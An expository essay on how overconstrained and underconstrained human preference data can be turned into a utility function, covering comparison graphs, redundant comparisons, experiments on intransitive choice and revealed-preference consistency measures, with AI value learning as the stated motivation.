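# Overconstrained and Underconstrained Preferences: Turning Inconsistent Human Preference Data into a Consistent Utility Function

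## Comparisons, preference orderings and utility functions

Preference data record which options people judge better than others, where an option is anything a person can prefer or disprefer, such as a job, an outcome or a state of the world. Economists, decision theorists and many AI researchers summarize these data with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. This often fails. When people have made many comparisons, some may contradict others so that no utility function can satisfy them all, and the data are then overconstrained. When people have made few comparisons, several utility functions that rank or space the options differently fit equally well, and the data are underconstrained. One person's answers can have both problems.

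Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want, face this problem in practice because a system asked to act on a person's preferences may well receive data that no utility function fits. Much of the field had assumed that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences, an assumption that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and disputes. Stuart Armstrong built his research agenda on the premise that human values are "changeable, manipulable, contradictory, and underdefined", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's 2019 summary. His *Full toy model for preference learning* tries to capture all the preferences of a simple agent in one utility function, even though those preferences are contradictory and underdefined.

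### What preference data look like

Preference data comes in several forms. An observer may infer a preference from a person's choice of one job over another. A person may also rank options from best to worst or judge them two at a time. Each pairwise judgement can include a strength, which is the stated gap in value between the two options.

Some surveys ask people to name an option equal in value to a given one, rather than to compare two given options. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) describes an experiment in which 44 University of Michigan students each answered 42 questions of roughly this kind: how many further years of healthy life, for certain, would be worth as much to you as an even chance of living either *m* or *n* years? Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes' utilities, so an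 answer of *p* years gives the equation u(m) + u(n) = 2u(p), which places *p* halfway in value between *m* and *n*. Each student's answers give 42 such equations.

Most of economic theory uses a simpler notion of preference. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) treats a person's preferences as the answers to an imagined questionnaire with one question for every pair of options and three possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equally good. The answers leave out intensity, so "slightly better" and "much better" count as the same answer. People can also have preferences about things they never choose between, such as the weather, or what they would have done had they lived 3,000 years ago. Choices cannot reveal these preferences, which is one reason to ask people questions as well as watch what they do.

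A questionnaire that compares every pair of options needs 15 questions for six options and 4,950 for a hundred. The basic results of textbook choice theory require even more data. As *Choice, Preferences and Utility* points out, they assume that an observer sees what the person would choose from every non-empty subset of the options, including any ties. For six options, that means 57 menus with at least two items.

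Real data usually fall far short of either standard. Take a person who compares six jobs, A to F, and gives five judgements with strengths:

- A over B, strength 6
- B over C, strength 2
- C over A, strength 1
- C over D, strength 2
- E over F, strength 1

The person has answered five of fifteen possible questions, and three of the five answers already run in a circle.

### Preference relations

The formal theory starts from one relation, "at least as good as", which economists write x ≽ y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an entry revised in 2022, builds the two everyday notions out of it:

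- Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. Someone who would take a nursing post over a sales post, and would not accept the reverse, strictly prefers nursing.
- Indifference, x ~ y, holds when x ≽ y and y ≽ x. Two identical posts on different floors of the same building might leave someone indifferent.

Two further properties concern the whole set of options.

- A relation is complete when, for every x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Someone who can weigh nursing against sales, sales against teaching and teaching against nursing, if only to declare a tie, has a complete relation over those three.
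- A relation is transitive when x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. If nursing is at least as good as sales, and sales at least as good as teaching, then nursing is at least as good as teaching.

In the technical sense, a preference relation is complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein define completeness to include self-comparison, so x ≽ x always holds. Questionnaires don't ask people to compare an option with itself, but the theorem below depends on this condition.

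Completeness is a strong requirement, and people can often do without it. Someone who knows that A is the best of five jobs does not need to compare the other four. Even careful people can have incomplete preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a parent who counts one holiday as at least as good as another only when all her children do. Her preference relation is transitive, but it does not rank any two holidays on which the children disagree. She is not indifferent between them, because she has not judged them equal.

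If ≽ is transitive, strict preference and indifference are transitive too, and no chain of preferences that contains a strict one can return to its starting point. A chain that does return, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is called a cycle. Philosophers disagree about whether rational people must avoid cycles. Most economists think they must, often arguing that a trader could drain money from anyone with cyclic preferences.

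A person can satisfy both conditions without thinking in numbers. For example, a computer shopper might always choose the machine with more memory and compare screens only to break ties. This rule ranks every pair of computers and never produces a cycle.

### Utility functions

A utility function *u* represents a relation when x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this requires only that numbers could have produced the person's preferences, not that the person consults or even has any numbers. In one of their examples, a person prefers *a* to *b*, is indifferent between *b* and *c*, and prefers *c* to *d*. Assigning 5, −1, −1 and −17 to *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* respectively represents that ordering.

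With finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. In that case, one such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as.

For a relation with both properties, let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself.

If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So every option counted in u(y) is also counted in u(x), and u(x) ≥ u(y).

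Now suppose x ≽ y does not hold. Then y ≽ x by completeness, so by the argument above, every option in x's count is also in y's. But y's count also includes y itself, which x's count does not, because x ≽ y does not hold. So u(y) is larger than u(x). Together, the two cases prove that x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

Conversely, any function that gives each option a number defines a preference relation in which x is at least as good as y when x's number is at least as large as y's. This relation is complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers. A relation that lacks either property therefore has no utility function.

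In the four-option example, the counts are 4 for *a*, 3 each for *b* and *c*, and 1 for *d*. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the theorem with a different construction. They assign 1 to the worst options, remove them, assign 2 to the worst of those remaining, and so on, which gives 3 for *a*, 2 each for *b* and *c*, and 1 for *d*. Neither method works for the six jobs, because a function consistent with the person's first three answers would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

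The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when there are infinitely many options. His counterexample applies the computer shopper's rule to pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, in which the larger first number always wins and the second number only breaks ties. A utility function would need a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1) for every first number x, and these gaps could not overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are uncountably many gaps and only countably many fractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mistakenly cites this example as a failure that can occur even on a finite set. The problem does not arise when a person compares jobs or a survey uses a fixed list of items.

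### Ordinal and cardinal utility

If a utility function represents a relation, so does any strictly increasing function of it, because the order stays the same. Such utility is called ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. For example, the sequences 5, −1, −1, −17 and 4, 3, 3, 1 represent the same preferences, so the large drop to −17 does not mean that *d* is especially bad.

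With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences between utilities are also meaningful, as they are with temperature. The difference between 43°C and 41°C equals the difference between 29°C and 27°C, and converting to Fahrenheit changes all four numbers but keeps the two differences equal. Similarly, a cardinal utility function *u* can be replaced by a·u + b, for any positive *a* and any *b*, and still represent the same preferences. The constant *b* shifts the zero and *a* changes the unit. Ratios between utilities would be meaningful only if preference had a natural zero point, as length does, and most attempts to measure preference measure only differences.

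Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of order, since nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to use people's preferences among gambles to work out how much more they prefer one option to another.

Stated strengths are a more direct route. The person simply reports the gap, and each comparison becomes an equation instead of an inequality. For the six jobs the two readings make these demands:

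| Comparison | If only order counts | If strengths count |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, strength 6 | u(A) > u(B) | u(A) − u(B) = 6 |
| B over C, strength 2 | u(B) > u(C) | u(B) − u(C) = 2 |
| C over A, strength 1 | u(C) > u(A) | u(C) − u(A) = 1 |
| C over D, strength 2 | u(C) > u(D) | u(C) − u(D) = 2 |
| E over F, strength 1 | u(E) > u(F) | u(E) − u(F) = 1 |

The strengths fix the unit but not the zero, so adding 10 to all six utilities would leave every equation unchanged. Reporting strengths is also harder than reporting which option is better. Someone may be quite sure that B beats C but have little idea whether the gap is 2 or 3, and the equation treats both judgments as equally certain.

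None of these rows compares B with D, or A with E. A function that represents a complete preference relation must match it on every pair, but partial data leave most pairs uncompared. Ha and colleagues therefore use a weaker test. A function is consistent with partial data if it gives the higher number to the preferred option in each recorded comparison and equal numbers to options that the person judged equal. The test sets no direct requirement on other pairs, so when there are too few comparisons, functions that pass it can rank the options differently.

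### The comparison graph

A drawing makes the structure of such data easier to see than a list does. Put down a point for each option and, for each comparison, draw an arrow from the preferred option to the other, with the strength beside it if there is one. The result is a comparison graph. For the six jobs it looks like this:

```
A ---6---> B ---2---> C ---2---> D
^                     |
+----------1----------+

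E ---1---> F
```

A cycle in the data is a closed loop of arrows. Here the arrows lead from A to B to C and back to A, while D belongs to no cycle. The drawing also has two separate pieces. Comparisons connect A, B, C and D, directly or indirectly, while E and F are connected only to each other. Each piece is a linked class, or a connected component in graph theory.

The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses such graphs, at first without the strengths. Arrows in both directions between two options stand for indifference. A missing arrow stands for incomparability, meaning that the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. This reading suits a graph of someone's complete state of mind, but it is too strong for recorded answers, where an arrow is usually missing because nobody asked about that pair.

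According to the same essay, consistent preferences without ties must have exactly one arrow between every pair of options, a pattern called a tournament, and the tournament must contain no cycles. Six jobs form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible tournaments. Only 720 of these have no cycles, one for each way of ordering the jobs from best to worst. The person in the example has given five arrows, three of which form a cycle, and left ten pairs blank.

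## What makes preference data overconstrained, underconstrained, or both

The cycle in the six-job graph makes the data overconstrained. The graph's split into two pieces also makes them underconstrained, because the person's answers give no information about whether E is better than A. The exact definitions depend on whether the comparisons come with strengths, and the case without strengths is simpler.

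### When only the order counts

Suppose each comparison records only which option is better. The data are overconstrained if no ordering of the options satisfies every comparison, which happens exactly when the comparison graph contains a cycle. An ordering that satisfied every comparison in a cycle would have to place each option in the cycle above itself. If there is no cycle, we can build an ordering that satisfies every comparison. We start from any option and keep moving to one that the person preferred to it. This walk cannot visit an option twice, so it must end at an option that nothing beats. We put that option at the top of the ordering, remove it from the graph, and repeat with the remaining options, placing each new one directly below the last.

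The data are underconstrained if more than one ordering fits them equally well. In a graph without cycles, only one ordering fits when the person has directly compared every pair of neighbours in that ordering. If two neighbours have no arrow between them, swapping them gives a second ordering that fits just as well. Ranking six jobs therefore takes at least five comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, and nobody can identify those pairs before knowing the order. Comparisons that link all the options may still not rank them. For example, someone who prefers A to B and A to C has linked three jobs but has not ranked B against C.

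If the graph has a cycle, no ordering satisfies every comparison, so "equally well" must be defined by a measure of fit. The simplest measure counts the comparisons that an ordering violates. Every strict ordering of the six jobs violates at least one of the three comparisons in the cycle, so the minimum is one violation. An ordering reaches that minimum if it violates only one comparison in the cycle and respects both C over D and E over F.

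| Comparison violated | Possible orders of A, B, C and D | Ways to place E and F | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | ABCD | 15 | 15 |
| A over B | BCAD, BCDA | 15 | 30 |
| B over C | CABD, CADB, CDAB | 15 | 45 |

The number 15 appears in every row because there are 15 ways to choose two of the six places for E and F, and E must take the higher one. Of the 720 strict orderings, 90 violate one comparison, 270 violate two, 270 violate three and 90 violate four.

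These 90 orderings agree on only two of the fifteen pairs, C over D and E over F, the two comparisons outside the cycle. They disagree even about A and B, although the person put that gap at 6, the largest of the five. Some of this disagreement would remain without E and F, because the three jobs in the cycle have three best orderings, ABC, BCA and CAB, each with one violation. A cycle can therefore make an ordering underconstrained as well as overconstrained.

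The pseudonymous blogger niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, calls the number of orderings closest to a graph the graph's "confusion". The distance from a graph to an ordering is the number of arrows to add or delete to turn the graph into the ordering. A complete ordering of six jobs has 15 arrows, one for each pair. Each of the 90 orderings with one violation is 12 changes away, because reaching it means deleting one of the person's five arrows and adding eleven new ones. An ordering with two violations takes 14 changes, because it requires one more deletion and one more addition. The closest orderings are therefore those with the fewest violations, and the six-job graph has a confusion of 90.

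niplav also asks whether adding information to someone's preferences is a larger change than removing it. The answer makes no difference to which strict orderings come out closest. Every ordering requires the same ten additions for the pairs that the person never compared, and each violation costs one further addition and one deletion, whatever price each carries.

Confusion can be high even when a graph has only one cycle. In niplav's main example, which has seven options and seven comparisons, five comparisons form a cycle and the other two attach to it, and 49 of the 5,040 possible orderings tie for closest to the graph. niplav also computed the average confusion of all possible graphs with up to four options, and of random samples of graphs with five and six. It rose from 1.9 for two options to 9.4 for four and about 40 for six, but fell as a share of all orderings from 94% to 39% to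 about 6%. These graphs are a poor model of what people say, since about half of their pairs have either no arrow or arrows in both directions.

### When strengths count

If the person also says how strongly they prefer X to Y, the comparison becomes an equation, u(X) − u(Y) = s, where s is the stated strength. The data are overconstrained if no set of utilities solves all the equations. They are underconstrained if several sets of utilities fit equally well and differ by more than a constant added to every utility, since adding a constant doesn't change the preferences.

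The two terms come from the study of systems of equations. Mathematicians usually call a system overdetermined if it has more equations than unknowns and underdetermined if it has fewer. That count is misleading for the six jobs, whose five equations in six unknowns have no solution.

A more reliable rule uses the number of options *n*, the number of comparisons *m* and the number of linked classes *c*. Every linked class of *k* options contains a spanning tree, which is a set of *k* − 1 comparisons that connects all the options without forming a loop. If the utility of one option is set to 0, adding or subtracting strengths along the tree gives the utility of every other option. There is only one route through the tree to each option, so the equations from these comparisons cannot conflict.

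Any other comparison in the class joins two options whose gap the tree has already fixed. It is redundant, and it either agrees with the tree or contradicts it. Together the trees use *n* − *c* comparisons, one fewer than the number of options in each class. This leaves

m − (n − c) = m − n + c

redundant equations, each of which can cause a conflict.

The trees also required one arbitrary zero per class. Shifting all the classes by the same amount is harmless, but shifting one class relative to another changes how their options compare. The data therefore leave *c* − 1 offsets between classes undetermined.

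Graph theorists call *m* − *n* + *c* the cyclomatic number, a concept introduced by Gustav Kirchhoff, the physicist known for his laws of electric circuits. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (Bozóki and Tsyganok, 2017) connects those laws to its results on pairwise comparisons. Voltage is like utility in that only differences matter, the differences around any loop must add up to zero, and two circuits with no wire between them have no determinate voltage relative to each other.

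For the six jobs, *n* = 6, *m* = 5 and *c* = 2, so there is one redundant equation (5 − 6 + 2) and one missing offset (2 − 1).

To find the conflict, set u(D) to 0 and use the comparisons C over D, B over C and A over B. They give u(C) = 2, u(B) = 4 and u(A) = 10. The remaining comparison says that C is better than A by 1, but on these numbers C is worse than A by 8. The choice of tree matters, because the class has three spanning trees, one for each comparison in the cycle that a tree can omit:

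| Comparison omitted | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | u(D) | Resulting order | Stated gap | Gap in the resulting utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C, D | 1 | −8 |
| A over B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | B, C, A, D | 6 | −3 |
| B over C | 1 | −5 | 2 | 0 | C, A, D, B | 2 | −7 |

Each tree satisfies every comparison except the one it omits, which it misses by 9. The three trees put three different jobs on top.

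Let u(F) = *t*, where *t* is the missing offset, so that u(E) = *t* + 1. Every value of *t* is consistent with the preference for E over F. If *t* is 20, E and F rank above all four of the other jobs on any of the three trees, and if *t* is −20, they rank below all four. The person's five answers give no reason to choose one value over the other.

### Redundant comparisons that agree

The conflict of 9 is the sum of the strengths around the cycle, 6 + 2 + 1. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts, 2010) gives the general test, which is that data with strengths are consistent when the strengths around every loop add up to zero. Unlike a cycle, a loop can follow arrows in either direction, and following an arrow backwards makes its strength negative.

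This test is stricter than the test for orderings alone. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 6, B to C by 2 and A to C by 5. The ordering A, B, C satisfies all three comparisons, but the first two strengths imply a gap of 8 between A and C, so no utility function matches all three strengths. Data with a cycle, which fail the ordering test, also fail the stricter test, because utility differences around a cycle must add up to zero and positive strengths always add up to more than that.

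A redundant comparison can agree with the others. If the person had said "A over C, strength 8" instead of "C over A, strength 1", the loop would have added up to 6 + 2 − 8 = 0. The data would still have had one redundant equation, but a utility function would have satisfied all five comparisons. So *m* − *n* + *c* counts the independent ways the data could conflict, and the strengths determine whether they do.

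When a person's comparisons form a tree, some utility function always fits them perfectly, even if the person answered at random. A perfect fit is evidence of consistency only if some of the comparisons were redundant and could have contradicted the others.

Gaps in the data also make conflicts harder to find. If a person has compared every pair, checking every loop of three options is enough, since any conflict in a larger loop must also show up in at least one of them. This check can fail when some pairs are missing. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which every loop of three is consistent but a loop of six is not. An analyst who checked only the loops of three would wrongly conclude that a utility function fits.

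### Why the two defects do not cancel

Subtracting the number of missing offsets from the number of redundant equations gives

(m − n + c) − (c − 1) = m − n + 1,

which no longer depends on *c*. For the six jobs the result is 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so it might seem that the surplus makes up for the shortage. Five comparisons would indeed have been enough to link all six jobs in a single tree, with nothing redundant and nothing missing. But the person used one of the five to close the loop between A, B and C, and that left no comparison to connect E and F to the other jobs. The redundant answer is about A and C, so it cannot help to place E.

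Each further comparison between two options in the same class adds a redundant equation and leaves the number of offsets unchanged. A comparison that joins two classes removes one offset and adds no redundancy. The table shows this for the six jobs as the person answers more questions.

| Data | Comparisons | Linked classes | Redundant equations | Missing offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
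| Adding A against D and B against D | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Adding D against E instead | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All fifteen pairs | 15 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Asking about A and B again would also add a redundant equation, and the second answer might differ from the first. An interviewer could collect dozens of contradictions about A, B, C and D and still learn nothing about how any of them compares with E. With 100 options, 99 well-chosen comparisons determine every gap, so the other 4,851 of the 4,950 possible comparisons are redundant.

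Better statistical methods do not solve the problem of the missing offset. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) proves that, once the zero is fixed, the utilities that minimise the sum of squared errors are unique only if the graph is connected. The same holds for any measure of fit that uses only the gaps between compared options, because raising E and F together by 10 changes none of the five gaps and so leaves the score unchanged. The survey *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) reports the same condition for data in which people state ratios, such as "twice as good", instead of differences. Jiang and colleagues describe scores as unique up to an additive constant, which is right for a single linked class. If there are several classes, each has its own constant.

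One comparison between two classes is enough to fix the offset between them, but only if the comparison has a strength. Suppose the person withdraws "C over A", which leaves A, B, C, D in that order and 15 possible orderings of the six jobs. If the person then says that E is better than D, without saying by how much, this rules out only the ordering in which E and F both come below D, leaving 14. If the person says that E is better than D by 7, then E gets 7 and F gets 6. Both fall between A at 10 and B at 4, so only one ordering remains.

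This assumes that the person uses the same unit throughout. They might have rated E and F in a different survey, on a scale where a gap of 1 means something else. Linking the two classes would then require a conversion rate as well as an offset, and a single comparison could not determine both.

Even within a linked class, the data can determine some gaps much more precisely than others. Singh and colleagues assume that each stated strength is the true gap plus a random error, and compare several graph shapes with 4 to 512 options, keeping the total number of comparisons equal. The estimates vary most when the comparisons form a single chain and least when they cover every pair. In a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last options includes the error from every step between them. A star, in which people compare every option with one central option, does almost as well as covering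 every pair, since no two options are more than two steps apart. An interviewer who can ask only a few questions would therefore do better to have people compare many jobs with one familiar job than to have them compare each job with the next in a chain.

### Whether there is a canonical repair

In an early online forum discussion about encoding human preferences, one participant described a real person's preferences as a directed graph that is incomplete and can contain cycles. The participant argued that any method of making this graph complete and acyclic must change it somewhere, and that different methods will destroy different parts of what the person prefers. The participant doubted that there was a single canonical method.

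The comparisons among the six jobs are both overconstrained and underconstrained. Any complete ordering must contradict at least one comparison in the cycle and rank ten pairs that the person never compared. Minimizing the number of violations still leaves 90 candidates, and the three spanning trees produce three different favourites. Using a method that always returns one answer would not resolve this, because another such method could return a different answer, and the graph does not determine which method to use.

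Another participant objected that this treats mistakes as part of the person's preferences, when the aim should be to find the correct answers, which may differ from the ones people give. The first participant replied that whims are all anyone can observe, and that the objection requires some way to tell signal from noise. If "C over A" was a slip, the correct repair is to drop it. But the person would have given the same five answers if the slip had been "B over C", so an observer needs information from outside the graph to know which to drop.

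Armstrong describes human values as "contradictory" and "underdefined", which are the same two defects, and deals with them separately. His research agenda first extends a person's limited judgements to situations they have not considered, then weights conflicting judgements and adds them together. But his "underdefined" covers more than a missing offset, which the person could supply by answering one more question. His example is a preference for "natural" products. The word works well enough in an ordinary shop, where natural products also tend to be traditional and healthy. In unfamiliar settings, a product may have only some of these qualities, and the person may have no ready answer about which of them mattered.

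## How inconsistent human preferences are, and why

To find out whether "C over A" was a mistake, an observer can ask the person again. Psychologists have repeatedly given the same people the same choices, usually between small gambles, but they still disagree about how often people's preferences are truly cyclic.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment is by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose, using five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing:

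| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore this difference and take the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the table, but to take the better odds when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who does this consistently will prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and then e to a.

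He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers already leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

None of the eight students answered the same way every time, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. The matching version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the students violated this condition, and by Tversky's statistical test five of the violations were too large to put down to chance. All of them went in the direction he had predicted, whereas random answers should have produced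 cycles in both directions.

The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had imagined, choosing by prize when the probabilities were close and by probability otherwise. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

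The experiment shows that cycles can be reliable, but not that they are common, because Tversky designed the gambles to cause cycles and picked the students most likely to show them. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. When he gave 36 new students a short version of the test, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prizes.

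### Consistent preferences that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that choices like these need not come from intransitive preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences look cyclic, but she is picking whichever place is closer to where she taught that day. This gives the order A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Her choices across days violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ordering is consistent on each day.

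Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore tested a different condition. They assumed that a person has some strict ordering of the options at every moment, but that the ordering may vary from one moment to the next. This still limits what the person can do. Whenever someone with a consistent ordering prefers C to A, they must also prefer either B to A or C to B. So the share of the time that they choose C over A cannot be larger than the other two shares added together. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they can choose C over A at most 10% + 10% = 20% of the time. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, the condition is

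P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options, and is known as the triangle inequality. With five or fewer options, choice probabilities satisfy all the triangle inequalities exactly when some mixture of strict orderings could have produced them. The adviser's choices sit right on the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Tversky's first student chose d over a 55% of the time and e over d 15% of the time, so the limit for choosing e over a was 70% of the time, or 14 times out of 20. He chose e 17 times. But 20 repetitions are few, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance would produce departures this large about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated the condition by a statistically significant margin.

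They then reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied every triangle inequality and 29 broke at least one by an amount that chance could explain. The other two had significant violations, and both came from the same student.

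A test that rarely finds violations might be weak, so the researchers tried theirs on 1,000 simulated people whose choice probabilities violated the condition. It detected 76.6% of them. However, they drew these probabilities from the whole range of possible violations. The test would do worse on people who are only slightly intransitive, and those are the people most likely to turn up in an experiment.

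### The case for real cycles

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues gave the strongest reply in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), where they reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, including the one from 2011. They objected that failing to reject transitive preferences is weak evidence for them, because an intransitive model may fit the same choices better. In their main model, a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in odds, and which one matters more can change as the gambles get further apart. They compared models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another and penalise models flexible enough to fit almost anything.

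This method leads to a different conclusion about Tversky's first student. The intransitive model predicts his choices more than 10,000 times better than the triangle inequalities do. In the three experiments where every participant was analysed, a model that violates the triangle inequalities was the best supported for 20 of 77 people. Only one of those 20 was among the 18 students from 2011, and the other 19 came from the other two experiments.

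Ranyard and colleagues also used one set of choices from 60 people to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity in a second set. The second set strongly supported a model that violates it for 20 of the 29 people they had picked out, and for 5 of the other 31. This is hard to explain if the cycles are random errors. It does not rule out changing preferences, because a person like the adviser, with a stable mixture of orderings, would violate weak stochastic transitivity every time.

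The two sides therefore agree that most people's choices fit transitive preferences, even among gambles designed to cause cycles. They disagree about a minority, perhaps a quarter. Conclusions about this group depend on whether researchers ask if transitive preferences could have produced the choices or which model predicts the choices best.

*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) also found few cycles. Participants chose between ways of dividing a budget into three parts, and 69 of 76 gave transitive answers in every group of comparisons. One of the exceptions preferred 25–50–25 to 42–32–26, and 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, but 25–32–43 to 25–50–25. This is a weak test of consistency, because with only three options, someone who flipped a coin for each pair would avoid a cycle three times out of four. Only 26 of the 76 passed a stricter test, which required them to keep the same ordering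 when the experimenters transformed the options to three different degrees.

### Cycles in what people buy

Economists look for inconsistency in purchases as well as in answers to questions. A shopper who buys one basket of goods passes up every other basket that the same money would have bought, so a single purchase provides many comparisons. If a shopper spends $100 on basket X when basket Y would have cost $95, economists infer that the shopper prefers X to Y, since buying Y would have left $5 to spend. If Y would have cost exactly $100, economists infer only that the shopper likes X at least as much as Y.

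The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles among these comparisons. If a chain of purchases leads from X to Y, with each basket at least as good as the next, the shopper must never have bought Y when X would have cost strictly less. By Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of every good fits the purchases exactly.

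A shopper who passes the test may still have underconstrained preferences. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) points out that researchers on revealed preference mostly study whether purchases are consistent with the theory, rather than which utility function underlies them.

A shopper's choices either satisfy GARP or violate it, so economists also measure how far the choices are from satisfying it. For example, a shopper might spend $100 on meat and vegetables in each of two months. In the first month, meat costs $10 a kilogram and vegetables cost $5, and in the second the prices swap.

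| Basket | Cost in month 1 | Cost in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 8 kg meat, 4 kg vegetables | $100 (bought) | $80 |
| Y: 6 kg meat, 7 kg vegetables | $95 | $100 (bought) |

In month 1 the shopper bought X when Y was cheaper, and in month 2 they bought Y when X was cheaper. These choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which is a preference cycle of length two.

The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index. It multiplies every budget by the same factor, so that a purchase counts as evidence only against baskets that cost less than that fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest factor that removes the contradiction. Here, shrinking the budgets to just under $95 puts Y out of reach in month 1, so buying X no longer counts as evidence that the shopper preferred X to Y. The cycle disappears, and the index is 0.95. Breaking the cycle in month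 2 instead would mean shrinking the budgets below $80, so the index uses the smaller reduction. In effect, it treats the shopper as having preferred Y all along and wasted $5 in month 1.

There are several other ways to measure the same contradiction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compare three of them with the efficiency index:

- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together. For this shopper it is one half, because dropping either month leaves a consistent record.
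- The money pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the cycle. The trader could gain $5 on month 1's prices and $20 on month 2's, or 12.5% of the $200 spent.
- The minimum cost index is the cost of the cheapest comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle, as a share of spending. Removing the $5 comparison is enough, which gives 2.5%.

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had 24 months of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, and they invited the same customers to make 22 decisions in an experiment. In each decision, a customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that a coin flip would determine which account paid out.

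Few of the customers were perfectly consistent, but large inconsistencies were also uncommon. Only 28.2% satisfied GARP in the experiment and 15.5% in the supermarket. Their efficiency index averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Averages in earlier experiments with similar decisions ranged from 0.881 to 0.979. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower, and only 1.5% of them scored above 0.9 in the experiment.

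Although the averages were similar, a customer's index in the experiment did not predict their index in the supermarket on any of the four measures. The researchers also shuffled each customer's own choices across the different budgets 10,000 times, recalculating the index each time. In the experiment, 77% of customers did significantly better than their shuffled choices, but in the supermarket only 23% did. Most shoppers' high supermarket scores were therefore close to what they would have got by spending the same proportions in a random order.

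These results also provide little evidence about the longer cycles that Tversky was looking for, because both of Chen and colleagues' main tests used two goods. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that, with two goods, any violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two purchases, as in the example above. It puts the average rate of violations due to transitivity, rather than to direct contradictions, at 7.7%.

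### Four causes of a cycle

The same three answers, A over B, B over C and C over A, can come about in at least four ways.

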